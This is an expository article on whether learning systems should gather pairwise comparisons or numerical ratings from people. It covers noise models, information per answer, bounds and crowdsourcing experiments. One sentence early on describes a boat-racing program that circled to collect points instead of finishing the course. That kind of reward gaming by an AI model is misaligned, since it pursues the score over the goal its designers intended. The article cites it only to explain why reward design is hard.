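# Preferences or numerical rewards: when should a learning system ask a human for feedback?

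## What can a learner ask a human, and what does asking cost?

Many learning systems improve by choosing an option, observing how good the result is, and using that to choose better next time. When only a person can judge the result, the system has to ask, which takes time and money. The person can answer with a comparison (or pairwise preference), which means picking the better of two options without saying how much better it is. The person can also give a numerical reward, which is a number for a single option and is called a rating when a person gives it on a fixed scale. Each request for either kind of answer is a query.

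### A choice among ten replies

Suppose an assistant has to draft 100 email replies for one user. It can write ten kinds of reply, such as formal, friendly or very short, and doesn't know at first which kind the user likes. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandits", a nickname for slot machines. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards are unknown, and choosing one doesn't change the choices available later.

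Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, formal replies are worth 0.8 to this user on average and friendly ones 0.7, a gap of 0.1. If formal replies are the best of the ten kinds, every friendly draft loses 0.1. The assistant's regret is the sum of such losses over all 100 rounds. An assistant that picked at random among kinds with an average value of 0.5 would lose about 0.3 a round and finish with a regret of about 30. Some regret is close to unavoidable, because the assistant has to try kinds of reply that may turn out badly in order to find the good ones, and each trial uses a round that could have gone to the kind that looks best so far.

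To manage that trade-off, a learner can keep a probability distribution over the unknown values and update it after each answer to get a posterior. Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, draws one set of values at random from the posterior and chooses the option that is best under that draw. *Online Learning from Human Feedback with Applications to Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Novoseller, 2021) describes a simple version for rewards that are either 1 or 0. Suppose the reward is 1 when the user sends a draft unchanged. If formal drafts have succeeded eight times out of ten, the posterior for their success rate is a bell-like curve with its mean at 0.75. Friendly drafts are still untried, so their posterior is flat from 0 to 1. If these are the only two options, the friendly draw is higher a quarter of the time, so the assistant tries a friendly draft about that often. After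 four friendly drafts have failed in a row, that chance drops to about one in 200. The assistant explores less as evidence accumulates, without needing a preset schedule.

The simulations in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2024) also use ten options and 100 rounds by default. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains systems on people's judgements of their output.) Each option has four features, and its value is a weighted sum of them. The learner therefore has to find four weights instead of ten separate values, and an answer about one option also gives it information about similar options.

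In many tasks, unlike in a bandit, each choice changes the situation in which the next one is made. An assistant that plans a journey picks a flight first, and the flight determines which hotels and trains still make sense. The learner therefore needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The number of possible policies grows quickly. With three possible situations, two actions and four steps, there are already 4,096 fixed policies. Feedback is also harder to use. If the user prefers one whole itinerary to another, the learner still has to work out which steps led to that preference, a problem called credit assignment. Drafting a single reply to one message avoids these difficulties, so Agnihotri and colleagues can treat the fine-tuning of a language model as a bandit, with the model's possible outputs as the options.

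### Two kinds of answer, two models of noise

People are inconsistent, so each kind of answer needs a model of its errors. For numerical rewards the usual model is the true value plus Gaussian noise:

$$R = v + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $v$ is the true value of the option and $\sigma$ is the typical size of the error. If $v$ is 0.7 for friendly replies and $\sigma$ is 0.3, about two in three scores will lie between 0.4 and 1.0. The model assumes that errors are independent and centred on the truth, so it doesn't account for a person's scale drifting over a session, which Novoseller lists among the reasons to distrust people's scores.

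For comparisons the standard is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the gap between them. Agnihotri and colleagues add a parameter β, the deliberateness of the rater:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (v_A - v_B)}}$$

At β = 0 the rater answers at random. As β grows, the rater picks the option that he or she believes to be better more and more reliably. The formula gives these chances of picking the better option:

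| Deliberateness β | Gap 0.05 | Gap 0.1 | Gap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 51% | 52% | 62% |
| 10 | 62% | 73% | 99% |
| 50 | 92% | 99% | almost 100% |

The model uses only the product of β and the gap, so a careless rater with two very different options can produce the same pattern of answers as a careful rater with two similar ones. This is why 62% appears twice in the table. The model also fixes the values only up to an added constant, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. A user who detests all ten kinds of reply could therefore give exactly the same comparisons as one who loves them all.

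A second limit is that the model assigns every option one value, which forces the preferences into a consistent order. No set of values can represent someone who tends to prefer formal to friendly, friendly to short, and short to formal, so the model won't fit that person's preferences however much data it has. Fang and colleagues describe this restriction in terms of free parameters. Ten options form 45 pairs, each with its own preference probability, but the Bradley–Terry model has only nine free parameters with which to produce all 45 probabilities.

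The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a related model in 1927. In the version that Novoseller uses, the person forms an inner valuation of each option, equal to its true value plus Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$, and picks the option with the higher valuation:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{v_A - v_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, and the $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the difference contains the noise of both valuations. In Thurstone's model, a rating would give the inner valuation itself, while a comparison shows only which of two valuations was higher.

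The choice between the logistic and normal curves hardly matters in practice. Bowling, Khasawneh and colleagues (2009), in *A logistic approximation to the cumulative normal distribution*, found that a logistic curve with the constant 1.702 stays within 0.0095 of the normal curve everywhere. A Bradley–Terry rater with deliberateness β therefore behaves almost exactly like a Thurstone rater whose noise is about 1.7/β on the difference between two options, or about 1.2/β on each option. For β = 10, these are 0.17 and 0.12, on the same scale as the values. The logistic curve has somewhat longer tails, so it allows for slightly more mistakes between options that are far apart in value. The models don't justify using 1.2/β as the noise in the same person's ratings, because rating a reply and choosing between two replies are different tasks. Agnihotri and colleagues give the two kinds of answer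 separate noise parameters.

### Where the numbers come from

The literature uses the word "reward" for numbers of quite different origin, and the origin decides whether a number takes up anyone's time.

Some numerical rewards come from the environment, such as a game score, a sale, or a draft that the user sends unchanged. They need no human attention once a designer has written down what counts as success, but writing that down is the hard part. Novoseller gives the example of an OpenAI boat-racing program that never finished the course because it collected more points by circling and hitting the same three targets repeatedly.

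Other numerical rewards come from a person who watches the system and scores its actions, so each one takes human time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two early methods that interpret these scores differently. TAMER treats a score as a sample of how good an action is in the long run, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. COACH treats it as a sample of how much better the action is than what the system currently tends to do, so the same action can deserve praise when the system is a beginner but none once it is an expert.

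The remaining source is a model trained to score, usually called a reward model. Agnihotri and colleagues explain that developers rely on such "AutoRaters" during live training because keeping human raters on call for an active learner is expensive. A trained scorer needs only computation to produce numbers, because people gave their judgments earlier. Developers fit most reward models to large sets of pairwise preferences, often with the Bradley–Terry formula, so many of the numerical rewards in current use are derived from comparisons. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the preferences the formula predicts, so a 7 from such a model lacks the absolute meaning that a 7 from a person is supposed to have.

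### The price of an answer and the competence of the rater

The query cost, $c$, is the cost of one answer, and a learner needs it in the same units as reward to trade one off against the other. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the plainest formulation. At each step, the system chooses an action and whether to observe the resulting reward. Each observation costs $c$, and the system aims to maximize total reward minus total query cost. Rewards count toward the total even when the system doesn't observe them. In warmTSOF, an algorithm that Agnihotri and colleagues add in an appendix, the learner sees a numerical reward in every round, and $c$ is the cost of an additional comparison. A query cost of 0.2 therefore covers different feedback in the two settings.

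Treating the cost of asking as a single constant $c$ is a simplification. Money is the easiest cost to express as a number, but people's patience often runs out first. Novoseller quotes a 2008 computer graphics study that describes more than 50 queries per user as unacceptable in a real application. In Novoseller's own work with robotic leg exoskeletons, each person walked 30 trial gaits in the learning phase and gave at most 29 comparisons between consecutive ones. Each comparison required physically trying both options, so the trials were as much of a burden as the questions. Comparisons can also reduce reward. If an assistant shows a user one good draft and one poor one, the user has to read the poor one, and the usual definition of regret for learning from comparisons counts both. Speed is another limit, since a system that acts many times a second cannot get a person's verdict on each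 action as it happens.

What the answer is worth depends on who gives it. Deliberateness covers only one way of being wrong, which is failing to pick the option one believes to be better. A rater can also believe the wrong thing. Agnihotri and colleagues capture this with a second parameter, the knowledgeability λ. (Both parameters belong to warmPref-PS, their algorithm for combining old comparisons with new numerical rewards.) If θ stands for the true weights on the features, the rater works from a private version ϑ:

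$$\vartheta \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta, I/\lambda^2)$$

The rater's idea of each weight is off by a random error of typical size 1/λ. If two replies differ by one unit in a single feature and have a true gap of 0.1, a rater with λ = 10 has a 16% chance of believing the worse one is better. With λ = 100, the chance is almost zero.

Competence combines both parameters, but errors from each need different remedies. Slips due to low deliberateness are independent from one answer to the next, so repeating the question averages them out. If the error is in ϑ, a rater with high β and low λ will give the same wrong answer every time, and only another rater or a numerical reward will expose it. Such an error can also be a difference in taste rather than a mistake. When the comparisons come from the general public and the assistant serves one user, λ measures how closely that user's tastes match everyone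 else's.

The model favours numerical rewards by centring them on the true θ, whereas comparisons depend on the rater's imperfect ϑ. This is reasonable when the number is the user's own satisfaction, which the assistant is trying to raise. It is optimistic when a hired annotator scores replies on the user's behalf, since an annotator who misjudges what the user wants will also misjudge it on a ten-point scale.

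### Two traditions and three decisions

Research on numerical rewards and research on comparisons developed separately. William Thompson proposed posterior sampling in 1933, and Herbert Robbins formulated the bandit problem in terms of regret, which he called loss, in 1952. In 1985 Lai and Robbins showed that any good algorithm must keep trying inferior options a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Comparisons were studied by psychologists and by statisticians of tournaments. Ernst Zermelo published what is now the Bradley–Terry model in 1929 to measure playing strength, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave it its modern form in 1952. Yisong Yue and colleagues brought the two areas together in 2012 when they formalised the dueling bandit, in which the learner picks two options each round and observes only which one wins. Work on multi-step problems also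 moved from scores to comparisons. Early systems such as TAMER, from 2009, learned from scores that people gave, and in 2011 two groups independently proposed learning from preferences instead. Today's training of language models on human comparisons descends from that approach.

A system that can draw on both kinds of answer must decide whether to ask now, which kind of answer to request, and whom to ask when several raters differ in price, knowledge and how deliberately they answer. Whether to ask depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain in later reward from having the answer before choosing. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) observes that a learner has no need to ask if it can already predict what the person would say. Most algorithms fix some of these decisions in advance. warmTSOF decides only whether to ask. It requests a comparison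 of its two best-looking options when their estimated values are close, and it always asks the rater who supplied its earlier data.

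## How much does one answer of each kind tell the learner?

A learner's choice between two options depends on the gap between them, and both ratings and comparisons provide evidence about that gap. Fisher information puts the two kinds of answer on one scale by measuring how precisely each lets the learner estimate the gap. If each answer carries information $I$, then $n$ independent answers give an estimate with a variance of about $1/(nI)$, so doubling the information per answer halves the number of answers needed for a given precision.

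### Where comparisons overtake ratings

Suppose the learner collects $n$ ratings with noise σ, half of them for A and half for B. The average for each option then has a variance of $2\sigma^2/n$. The estimated gap is the difference between the two averages, and its variance is the sum of theirs, $4\sigma^2/n$. One rating therefore carries the same information whatever the size of the gap:

$$I_{\text{rating}} = \frac{1}{4\sigma^2}$$

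With comparisons, the learner sees only how often each option wins. If the better option wins with probability $p$, its share of the wins in $n$ comparisons has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. The learner then has to convert this share into a gap. In the Bradley–Terry model, $p$ rises at a rate of $\beta p(1-p)$ as the gap grows, so a small error in $p$ becomes an error in the gap that is $1/(\beta p(1-p))$ times as large. Squaring that factor and multiplying it by the variance of the share gives $1/(n\beta^2 p(1-p))$, and so

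$$I_{\text{comparison}} = \beta^2\, p(1-p)$$

At an exact tie, $p$ is one half and the information from a comparison is $\beta^2/4$. Dividing this by the figure for a rating gives $(\beta\sigma)^2$, so near a tie a comparison gives the learner more information than a rating whenever $\beta\sigma$ exceeds 1. This condition holds when the rater would pick the better of two options more than 73% of the time if the gap between them equaled $\sigma$, the typical error of a rating.

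As the gap widens, comparisons lose their advantage. For β = 2 and σ = 1, the information per answer is:

| Gap | Chance that the better option wins | One comparison | One rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The two kinds of answer are equally informative when the gap between the options is about 1.3. At larger gaps, one option wins almost every comparison, and the results would look much the same if the gap were 50% larger.

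In the email example, formal and friendly replies differ by 0.1. If the user's ratings have noise σ = 0.3 and β is 10, then βσ is 3, and one comparison carries as much information as seven ratings. To identify the better kind of reply 95% of the time, the assistant would need either 11 comparisons or 98 ratings, nearly one for each of its 100 emails. For a careless user with β = 1 and the same rating noise, one rating carries as much information as about eleven comparisons.

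Fisher information measures how well the learner can estimate the size of the gap. Often the learner only needs to know which option is better, and comparisons remain effective for this when the gap is wide. With β = 2, σ = 1 and a gap of 2, a single comparison identifies the better option 98% of the time. One rating of each option does so 92% of the time, and the learner needs two ratings of each, four answers in all, to roughly match the single comparison.

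The same reliability can make it harder to learn how much better one option is than the other. For a fixed gap between two options, comparisons reveal the most about its size when the rater picks the better option about 92% of the time. A perfectly deliberate rater would pick the better option every time, so the learner could not tell a gap of 0.01 from one of 0.5.

### A rival of known value, and the price of an answer

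The break-even value of 1 assumes that the learner is equally ignorant about both options. If it already knows what B is worth, it can use all its ratings on A, and each one carries $1/\sigma^2$, four times as much information as before. A comparison of A with B carries the same information as before, so the break-even value of βσ rises from 1 to 2. For the rater in the table, a comparison and a rating would then be equally informative when A and B are worth the same, and a rating would be more informative at every other gap.

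Bandit learners tend to move towards this situation because they learn most about the option they use most. Comparisons with that option therefore lose some of their advantage as a run goes on. In the email example, one comparison would be worth seven ratings at the start, but fewer than two once the assistant had learned the value of formal replies.

Prices move the break-even value again. If a comparison costs $c_C$ and a rating costs $c_R$, the learner should divide each kind's information by its cost. Near a tie between two unknown options, comparisons then give better value when

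$$\beta\sigma > \sqrt{c_C / c_R}$$

and for a rival of known value the right-hand side doubles. If having to read two replies makes a comparison twice as expensive as a rating, the break-even value rises from 1 to 1.41. If choosing is so much quicker than scoring that a comparison costs half as much, it falls to 0.71. This rule assumes that the learner pays for both kinds of answer. In warmTSOF a numerical reward arrives in every round anyway, so the learner has to work out what a comparison would add to it.

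### When β varies from question to question

To use these formulas the learner needs a value for β, but it can estimate only the product of β and the gap from comparisons. The formulas also treat β as a fixed trait of the rater, whereas *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) lets it vary. In the economic theory behind Xing's model, a person for whom each unit of information takes effort κ chooses with β = 1/κ. A spelling mistake takes less effort to notice than a subtle factual error, so the same person can have a higher β for one pair of replies than for another. For a small gap δ, the learner needs on the order of $1/(\beta^2\delta^2)$ comparisons to tell which of two options is better, so halving β has the same effect as halving the gap.

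If raters rarely notice a large gap between two options, their votes may split evenly. The Bradley–Terry model then infers a small gap, and more answers of the same kind only confirm the split.

Uneven attention can even put options in the wrong order. In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, and most raters choose the better option in every pair. But B's advantage over C is easy to see, so the preference for B over C is five times as strong, in log odds, as the preference for A over either of the others. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons ranks B above A, because it gives B a high value to fit the lopsided vote between B and C.

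Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models' replies, and found more cyclic preference than sampling noise would produce. Uneven attention would explain the cycles, but differences in taste among voters could also create them. If attention is the cause, ratings from the same hurried people are unlikely to help, because someone who overlooks an error when comparing replies will probably overlook it when scoring them. The learner would need a better-informed source, or a way of asking that makes the difference between replies easier to see.

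### Why scores don't contain the comparisons

A common argument holds that ratings must always carry more information than comparisons, because two scores can be put in order but can't be recovered from that order. The argument reflects a theorem in information theory, the data-processing inequality, by which processing data cannot add information about its source.

The argument is correct in Thurstone's model, where ratings would reveal the rater's inner valuations. Near a tie, a comparison keeps $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the information in two ratings, one of each option. It still carries 1.27 times as much information as a single rating because it draws on two valuations. Measuring information per answer therefore somewhat favors comparisons, and a learner that pays for the rater's reading time should account for the second option the rater has to read.

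Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) point out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that people compare two things directly, rather than by scoring each and checking which score is higher. Someone can see at once which of two circles is bigger without having much idea what percentage of a box either one fills. Turning an impression into a number adds errors that a direct comparison avoids. In most of the tasks that Shah and colleagues gave to crowd workers, direct comparisons contained fewer errors than orderings computed from scores.

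Language models used as judges show a similar pattern. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports that their direct comparisons were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate than the scores they gave options one at a time, and that the difference was larger for the stronger judge. A designer therefore has to measure β and σ separately for each task, and βσ can fall on either side of the break-even value.

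### From two options to many

A learner usually has more than two options, and one might expect yes-or-no answers to fall further behind numbers as the list grows. Shah and colleagues tested this idea with minimax theory, which asks how large an error the best possible method would make on the set of values that suits it least. They considered $d$ items and $n$ answers. Raters either score every item equally often, with noise $\sigma_c$, or compare every pair equally often, with noise $\sigma_o$ on the difference between the two items. For ratings, the average squared error per item is exactly $d\sigma_c^2/n$. For comparisons in Thurstone's model, it lies between two bounds:

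$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n} \;\le\; \text{error per item} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

Here $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,(1-\Phi(2B/\sigma_o))$, and $B$ is the furthest that any item's value can lie from the average.

Both errors are proportional to $d/n$, so twice as many items require twice as many answers for the same accuracy per item. A longer list therefore doesn't increase the disadvantage of comparisons, and the choice between the two kinds of answer depends on how noisy each is.

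The theorem is much less useful for making that choice in practice, because its constants are loose. With $B$ and $\sigma_o$ both equal to 1, κ is about 0.022, and the upper bound is more than 500 million times the lower one. Ratings are then provably better if their noise is below about 0.004, and comparisons are provably better if it is above about 100. All the values lie between −1 and 1, so almost any realistic rater's noise falls between those thresholds, where the theorem doesn't establish which is better.

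The width of the band comes from the method of proof. Fisher information gives a much sharper answer for items that are nearly tied, provided that there are many answers, spread evenly. Comparisons then win when

$$\beta\sigma > \sqrt{\frac{2(d-1)}{d}}$$

The break-even value is 1 for two options, 1.34 for ten, and never more than 1.41. These figures apply only when the options are nearly equal in value, whereas the minimax bounds hold for all values within $B$ of the average, including sets with wide gaps, where comparisons give little information.

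*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), a later version of the work, covers the Bradley–Terry model as well as Thurstone's. It confirms that the choice depends on $\sigma_o$, $\sigma_c$ and $B$ but not on the number of items or answers. It also shows that $B$ matters because the worst-case error of comparisons has no upper limit if values may lie arbitrarily far apart, for the same reason that the information in the table shrinks towards zero. The exact boundary between the two regions remained open, though the constants were modest, between 0 and 9, in simulations with well-chosen pairs. *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee and Courtade) has since improved the lower bounds, which narrows the undecided band from one side.

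With comparisons, the error also depends on which pairs the learner asks about. Suppose the assistant puts its ten kinds of reply in a row and compares only neighbours. It then has to estimate the gap between the first and the last by adding nine estimated gaps, each with its own error. If the options are nearly tied, the variance of that sum is nine times what it would be if the assistant spread the same number of questions evenly over all 45 pairs. If it instead compares every kind of reply with one fixed reference kind, the variance of the estimated gap between any two of the others is only twice what it would be with all 45 pairs.

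Shah and colleagues worked out how the total squared error over all items depends on the number of items, $d$, and the number of comparisons, $n$, when the pairs are fixed in advance. The error is of the order of $d^2/n$ if the learner compares all pairs, or compares every item with one reference item. It is at least of the order of $d^3/n$ if the pairs form a chain, or if a single pair connects two groups of items. Ignoring constants, a chain of 100 items needs at least about 100 times as many comparisons as either of the first two designs to reach the same error.

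Comparing every pair isn't practical for long lists, since 100 items form 4,950 pairs. A sparse network of comparisons called an expander achieves the same $d^2/n$ rate with far fewer distinct pairs. In an expander, each item is compared with only a few others, but no group of items is poorly connected to the rest. Ratings don't require choosing pairs, because each one places an item directly on a common scale.

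### When the rating scale is coarse or distorted

That advantage depends on all raters using the same scale, and on the scale being fine enough to separate the options. Many real ratings are just a like or a dislike, and lenient people give more likes than strict ones. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, studied a model in which each user likes every item whose value exceeds a personal threshold. A user rates two items differently only if the user's threshold lies between the items' values, and the platform doesn't know anyone's threshold beforehand.

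Even if everyone agrees on the order of the items and nobody makes mistakes, an almost perfect ranking of $n$ items from numerical ratings requires on the order of $n^2$ users. Sorting by comparisons takes on the order of $n \log n$ questions. For 1,000 items, leaving constants aside, that is a million users against roughly ten thousand comparisons. The result favors comparisons because the model assumes that any user can order any two items correctly, however close they are, while real raters are least reliable on close pairs.

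Ratings can also be distorted without being coarse. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) allows the average rating to be any increasing function of the true value, so the better option still gets the higher rating on average. The learner gets a fixed set of answers, then chooses an option for each situation. In the paper's main example, the average rating is the square of the true value. Two options worth 0.2 and 0.1 get average ratings of 0.04 and 0.01, so a gap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.03.

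For example, suppose the choice is between an option worth δ and one worth nothing, and the noise is the same along the whole scale. The average ratings differ by only $\delta^2$. With $n$ ratings, the learner can detect a difference larger than roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the smallest δ it can detect shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$. Ji and colleagues derive this rate for the loss in their example. For comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model without distortion, the loss shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the loss therefore takes 16 times as many ratings, but only four times as many comparisons.

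The slow rate for ratings is a worst case. Squaring shrinks the gaps between options only in the lower half of the scale. Options worth 0.8 and 0.7 get average ratings of 0.64 and 0.49, so their gap grows from 0.1 to 0.15. This distortion may not hurt a learner at all if it has several good options to choose from. The faster rate for comparisons is mainly a guarantee for large samples, because the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of combinations of situation and option.

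Ji and colleagues also prove a more drastic result, that one algorithm's loss stays at a fixed level however many ratings it learns from. The algorithm subtracts a safety margin from each option's average rating. It fails because it is given the variance of the noise but not its shape, and the noise in this model can produce extreme scores. In the proof's example, the options far outnumber the ratings. Most poor options get no rating and some get just one, so a single extreme score can make one of them look best.

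The advantage of comparisons in this analysis depends on assuming that they are free of the distortion. Ji and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for two options, applying the same distortion to both ratings and comparisons. Ratings then needed fewer samples than comparisons whenever the noise variance of the ratings was at most 4. They conclude that comparisons have no provable advantage when both kinds of answer are equally biased and uncertain, and that comparisons probably succeed in practice because people compare with less bias than they rate.

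The figure of 4 favors ratings too much because the proof drops constant factors. Applying Hoeffding's inequality, which the paper's appendix states, to both kinds of answer gives a break-even variance of about 1 near a tie. This agrees with the condition βσ = 1, since the model fixes β at 1. When all values lie between 0 and 1, a rater with β = 1 is very careless and would prefer the best possible option to the worst only 73% of the time. The result therefore supports the narrower conclusion that when both kinds of answer share the same distortion, the choice between them depends on noise alone. For a rater with β = 10, comparisons near a tie would tell the learner more than ratings once σ exceeded 0.1.

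### Trading one situation against another

Even perfectly accurate comparisons can fail to show which of a user's preferences matters more. Suppose two users both like formal replies to clients and friendly replies to friends, but the assistant has to use one style for everyone. The first user might lose a contract over a friendly email, while the second has easygoing clients but friends who take offence at formal replies. Both users would give the same comparisons, yet the assistant should be formal for the first and friendly for the second.

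In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) turned this observation into an impossibility theorem about fine-tuning language models. Their proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts, with each model better on one of them. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt is more important. The developers' comparisons are identical, so an algorithm that learns only from such comparisons, however many it collects, must choose the same model for both developers, and that choice is wrong for one of them.

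The theorem assumes comparisons without noise. With Bradley–Terry noise, how often a response wins gives some evidence about the size of a gap, and standard training methods rely on it. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that this evidence is good enough. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so both win rates are close to 100% even though the medical improvement matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so the developer never observes a win rate for any pair.

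The theorem also covers only comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. A person could settle the example in the proof by comparing two whole models, or by saying which of two improvements matters more, because those comparisons go beyond a single situation. The theorem doesn't affect a learner that faces only one situation and can choose any option freely, since that learner only has to find the best option and doesn't have to trade off one situation against another.

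Whitfill and Slocum propose to ask people how much they would pay to replace one response with another. Each answer is a number that compares two responses instead of rating one. Its sign shows which response is better, and its size shows by how much. If people answer accurately and the value of money is the same from one prompt to the next, enough answers identify the best model. The study collected more than 25,000 of these judgements, but the payments were hypothetical, so the labellers had no financial reason to be accurate. They reported that adding an amount made each item take 6% to 10% longer.

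In the most direct test, labellers judged pairs of models that differed on three prompts, and also said which model they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum compared direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of fine-tuning on comparisons, with a variant that learns from how much labellers said they preferred one answer to the other. The variant favoured the model that the labeller preferred overall in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. Comparisons without amounts usually led to the right choice here, though they can't guarantee it.

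The largest gain came from a simulation in which a scoring model supplied the size of every gap. The variant earned a 50% higher average reward than DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Those sizes were exact, though, so the simulation shows how much they could help if people gave them without error.

The gains were smaller with real judgements. The variant won 5.9% of its contests against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 3.8% for DPO. On new pairs of responses, it matched the labellers' preferences about as often as DPO did (51.6% against 51.1%). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each pair by the amount that labellers would pay, the variant scored 56.7% and DPO 52.8%. The variant did worse than DPO on pairs that differed mainly in style (55.6% against 66.7%), as one would expect, because it gives up small improvements to secure larger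 ones.

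## How accurate and how costly are people's scores and comparisons?

Several research teams have measured the noise and the cost of comparisons and ratings by putting the same items to people in both formats.

### Seven tasks in two formats

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. In each experiment, they randomly assigned 100 subjects to either a scoring or a comparing version of a task. In the spelling task, scorers counted the misspelled words in each of eight paragraphs, while comparers saw the paragraphs in pairs and picked the one with more mistakes. Other subjects judged how much of a box each of 25 circles filled, the ages of ten people in photographs, 16 distances between American cities, or the pitch of ten piano notes. The last two tasks, judging ten advertising taglines and the relevance of 20 image search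 results, had no right answers.

The researchers turned the scores into choices so they could compare the two formats. They took two consecutive items and checked whether the scorer had given the right one the higher score, counting a tie as half an error.

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
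| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

People made fewer errors in every task when they compared items than when they scored them. With about 50 people per format, the small differences for ages and taglines could be due to chance, but the difference for distances is far too large for that. When the same person estimated two distances separately, the estimates ranked them correctly barely more often than chance, while people who compared the distances directly were right 83% of the time. The figures for search results and taglines show how often subjects disagreed with each other, which is higher than any one person's error rate. For example, two people who each make independent mistakes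 18% of the time will disagree about 29% of the time.

Comparing was up to 3.6 times as fast as scoring over a whole task, but the time per answer depends on how many pairs people compared, which Shah and colleagues don't report. If each item appeared in only one pair, comparers gave half as many answers as scorers. A spelling comparison would then have taken 36 seconds, against 66 for a count, and a distance comparison about 11 seconds, against 19 for an estimate. The times per answer would have been within 15% of each other for circles, ages, piano notes and search results, and a tagline comparison would have taken longer than a score (50 seconds against 34). If the pairs overlapped, so that most items appeared twice, comparing would have been faster per answer in all seven tasks.

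To see whether fewer errors also led to better estimates, Shah and colleagues took three of the tasks and repeatedly drew five scorers and five comparers at random. They estimated the items' values from each group's answers, using Thurstone's model for the comparisons, and put the estimates and the true values on a scale from −1 to 1. The averages over 100 draws were:

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Rank correlation, comparing | Rank correlation, scoring |
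|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Spelling | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Comparisons had half the squared error of scores for distances and about the same error for spelling. They gave a better ranking in all three tasks. However, the test kept the number of workers equal, not their time. At the median speeds, five people needed 12 minutes in total to compare the paragraphs and 44 minutes to count the spelling mistakes, so comparisons reached a similar squared error in about a quarter of the time.

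### Scores and choices for the same replies

A language model's reply rarely has a true value to check people's judgments against, but researchers can still test whether the reply people choose is also the one they score higher.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had 13 Mechanical Turk workers score 1,000 replies from 1 to 7, and 13 others compare the same replies in 500 pairs. Four workers answered each question. Workers earned $18 an hour, and the 6,000 answers cost about $1,000. That averages about 17 cents, or 33 seconds of paid time, per answer across both formats.

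The scores and the choices matched in only 40.6% of pairs. Most of the mismatches involved ties:

| Result for a pair of replies | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same reply | 27% |
| Both formats gave a tie | 13% |
| One format gave a tie, the other a winner | 45% |
| The formats favoured opposite replies | 14% |

Outright contradictions were therefore much rarer than the headline figure suggests. When scores and comparisons both produced a winner, it was the same one about two times in three. The link is still weak, because unrelated answers with the same shares of ties would have matched in 33% of pairs.

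Some of the mismatch comes from differences between the people who compared replies and the people who scored them. Even among the comparers, a fourth worker agreed with the majority of the other three only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when just one side called a tie. Among the scorers, the fourth worker's score differed from the average of the other three by 1.08 points, which is a lot given that about 80% of the replies scored above 4. The format also seems to change what people focus on. In one case, the comparers preferred a dense reply to a dull one, while the scorers marked the dense reply down heavily for its density and for not following the instructions.

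In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had the same annotators score and compare replies. For each prompt, three to five annotators scored two replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then chose the better reply and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't mark the replies as tied, though they could reject both as invalid. Preference strength had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores.

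This figure is much higher than Bansal and colleagues' results would suggest, and the study's design explains at least part of the difference. Someone who has just given one reply a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to then prefer the second. Wang and colleagues also averaged the three most similar answers for each pair, which removes much of the noise. Even so, when two replies had the same helpfulness score on the five-point scale, the annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

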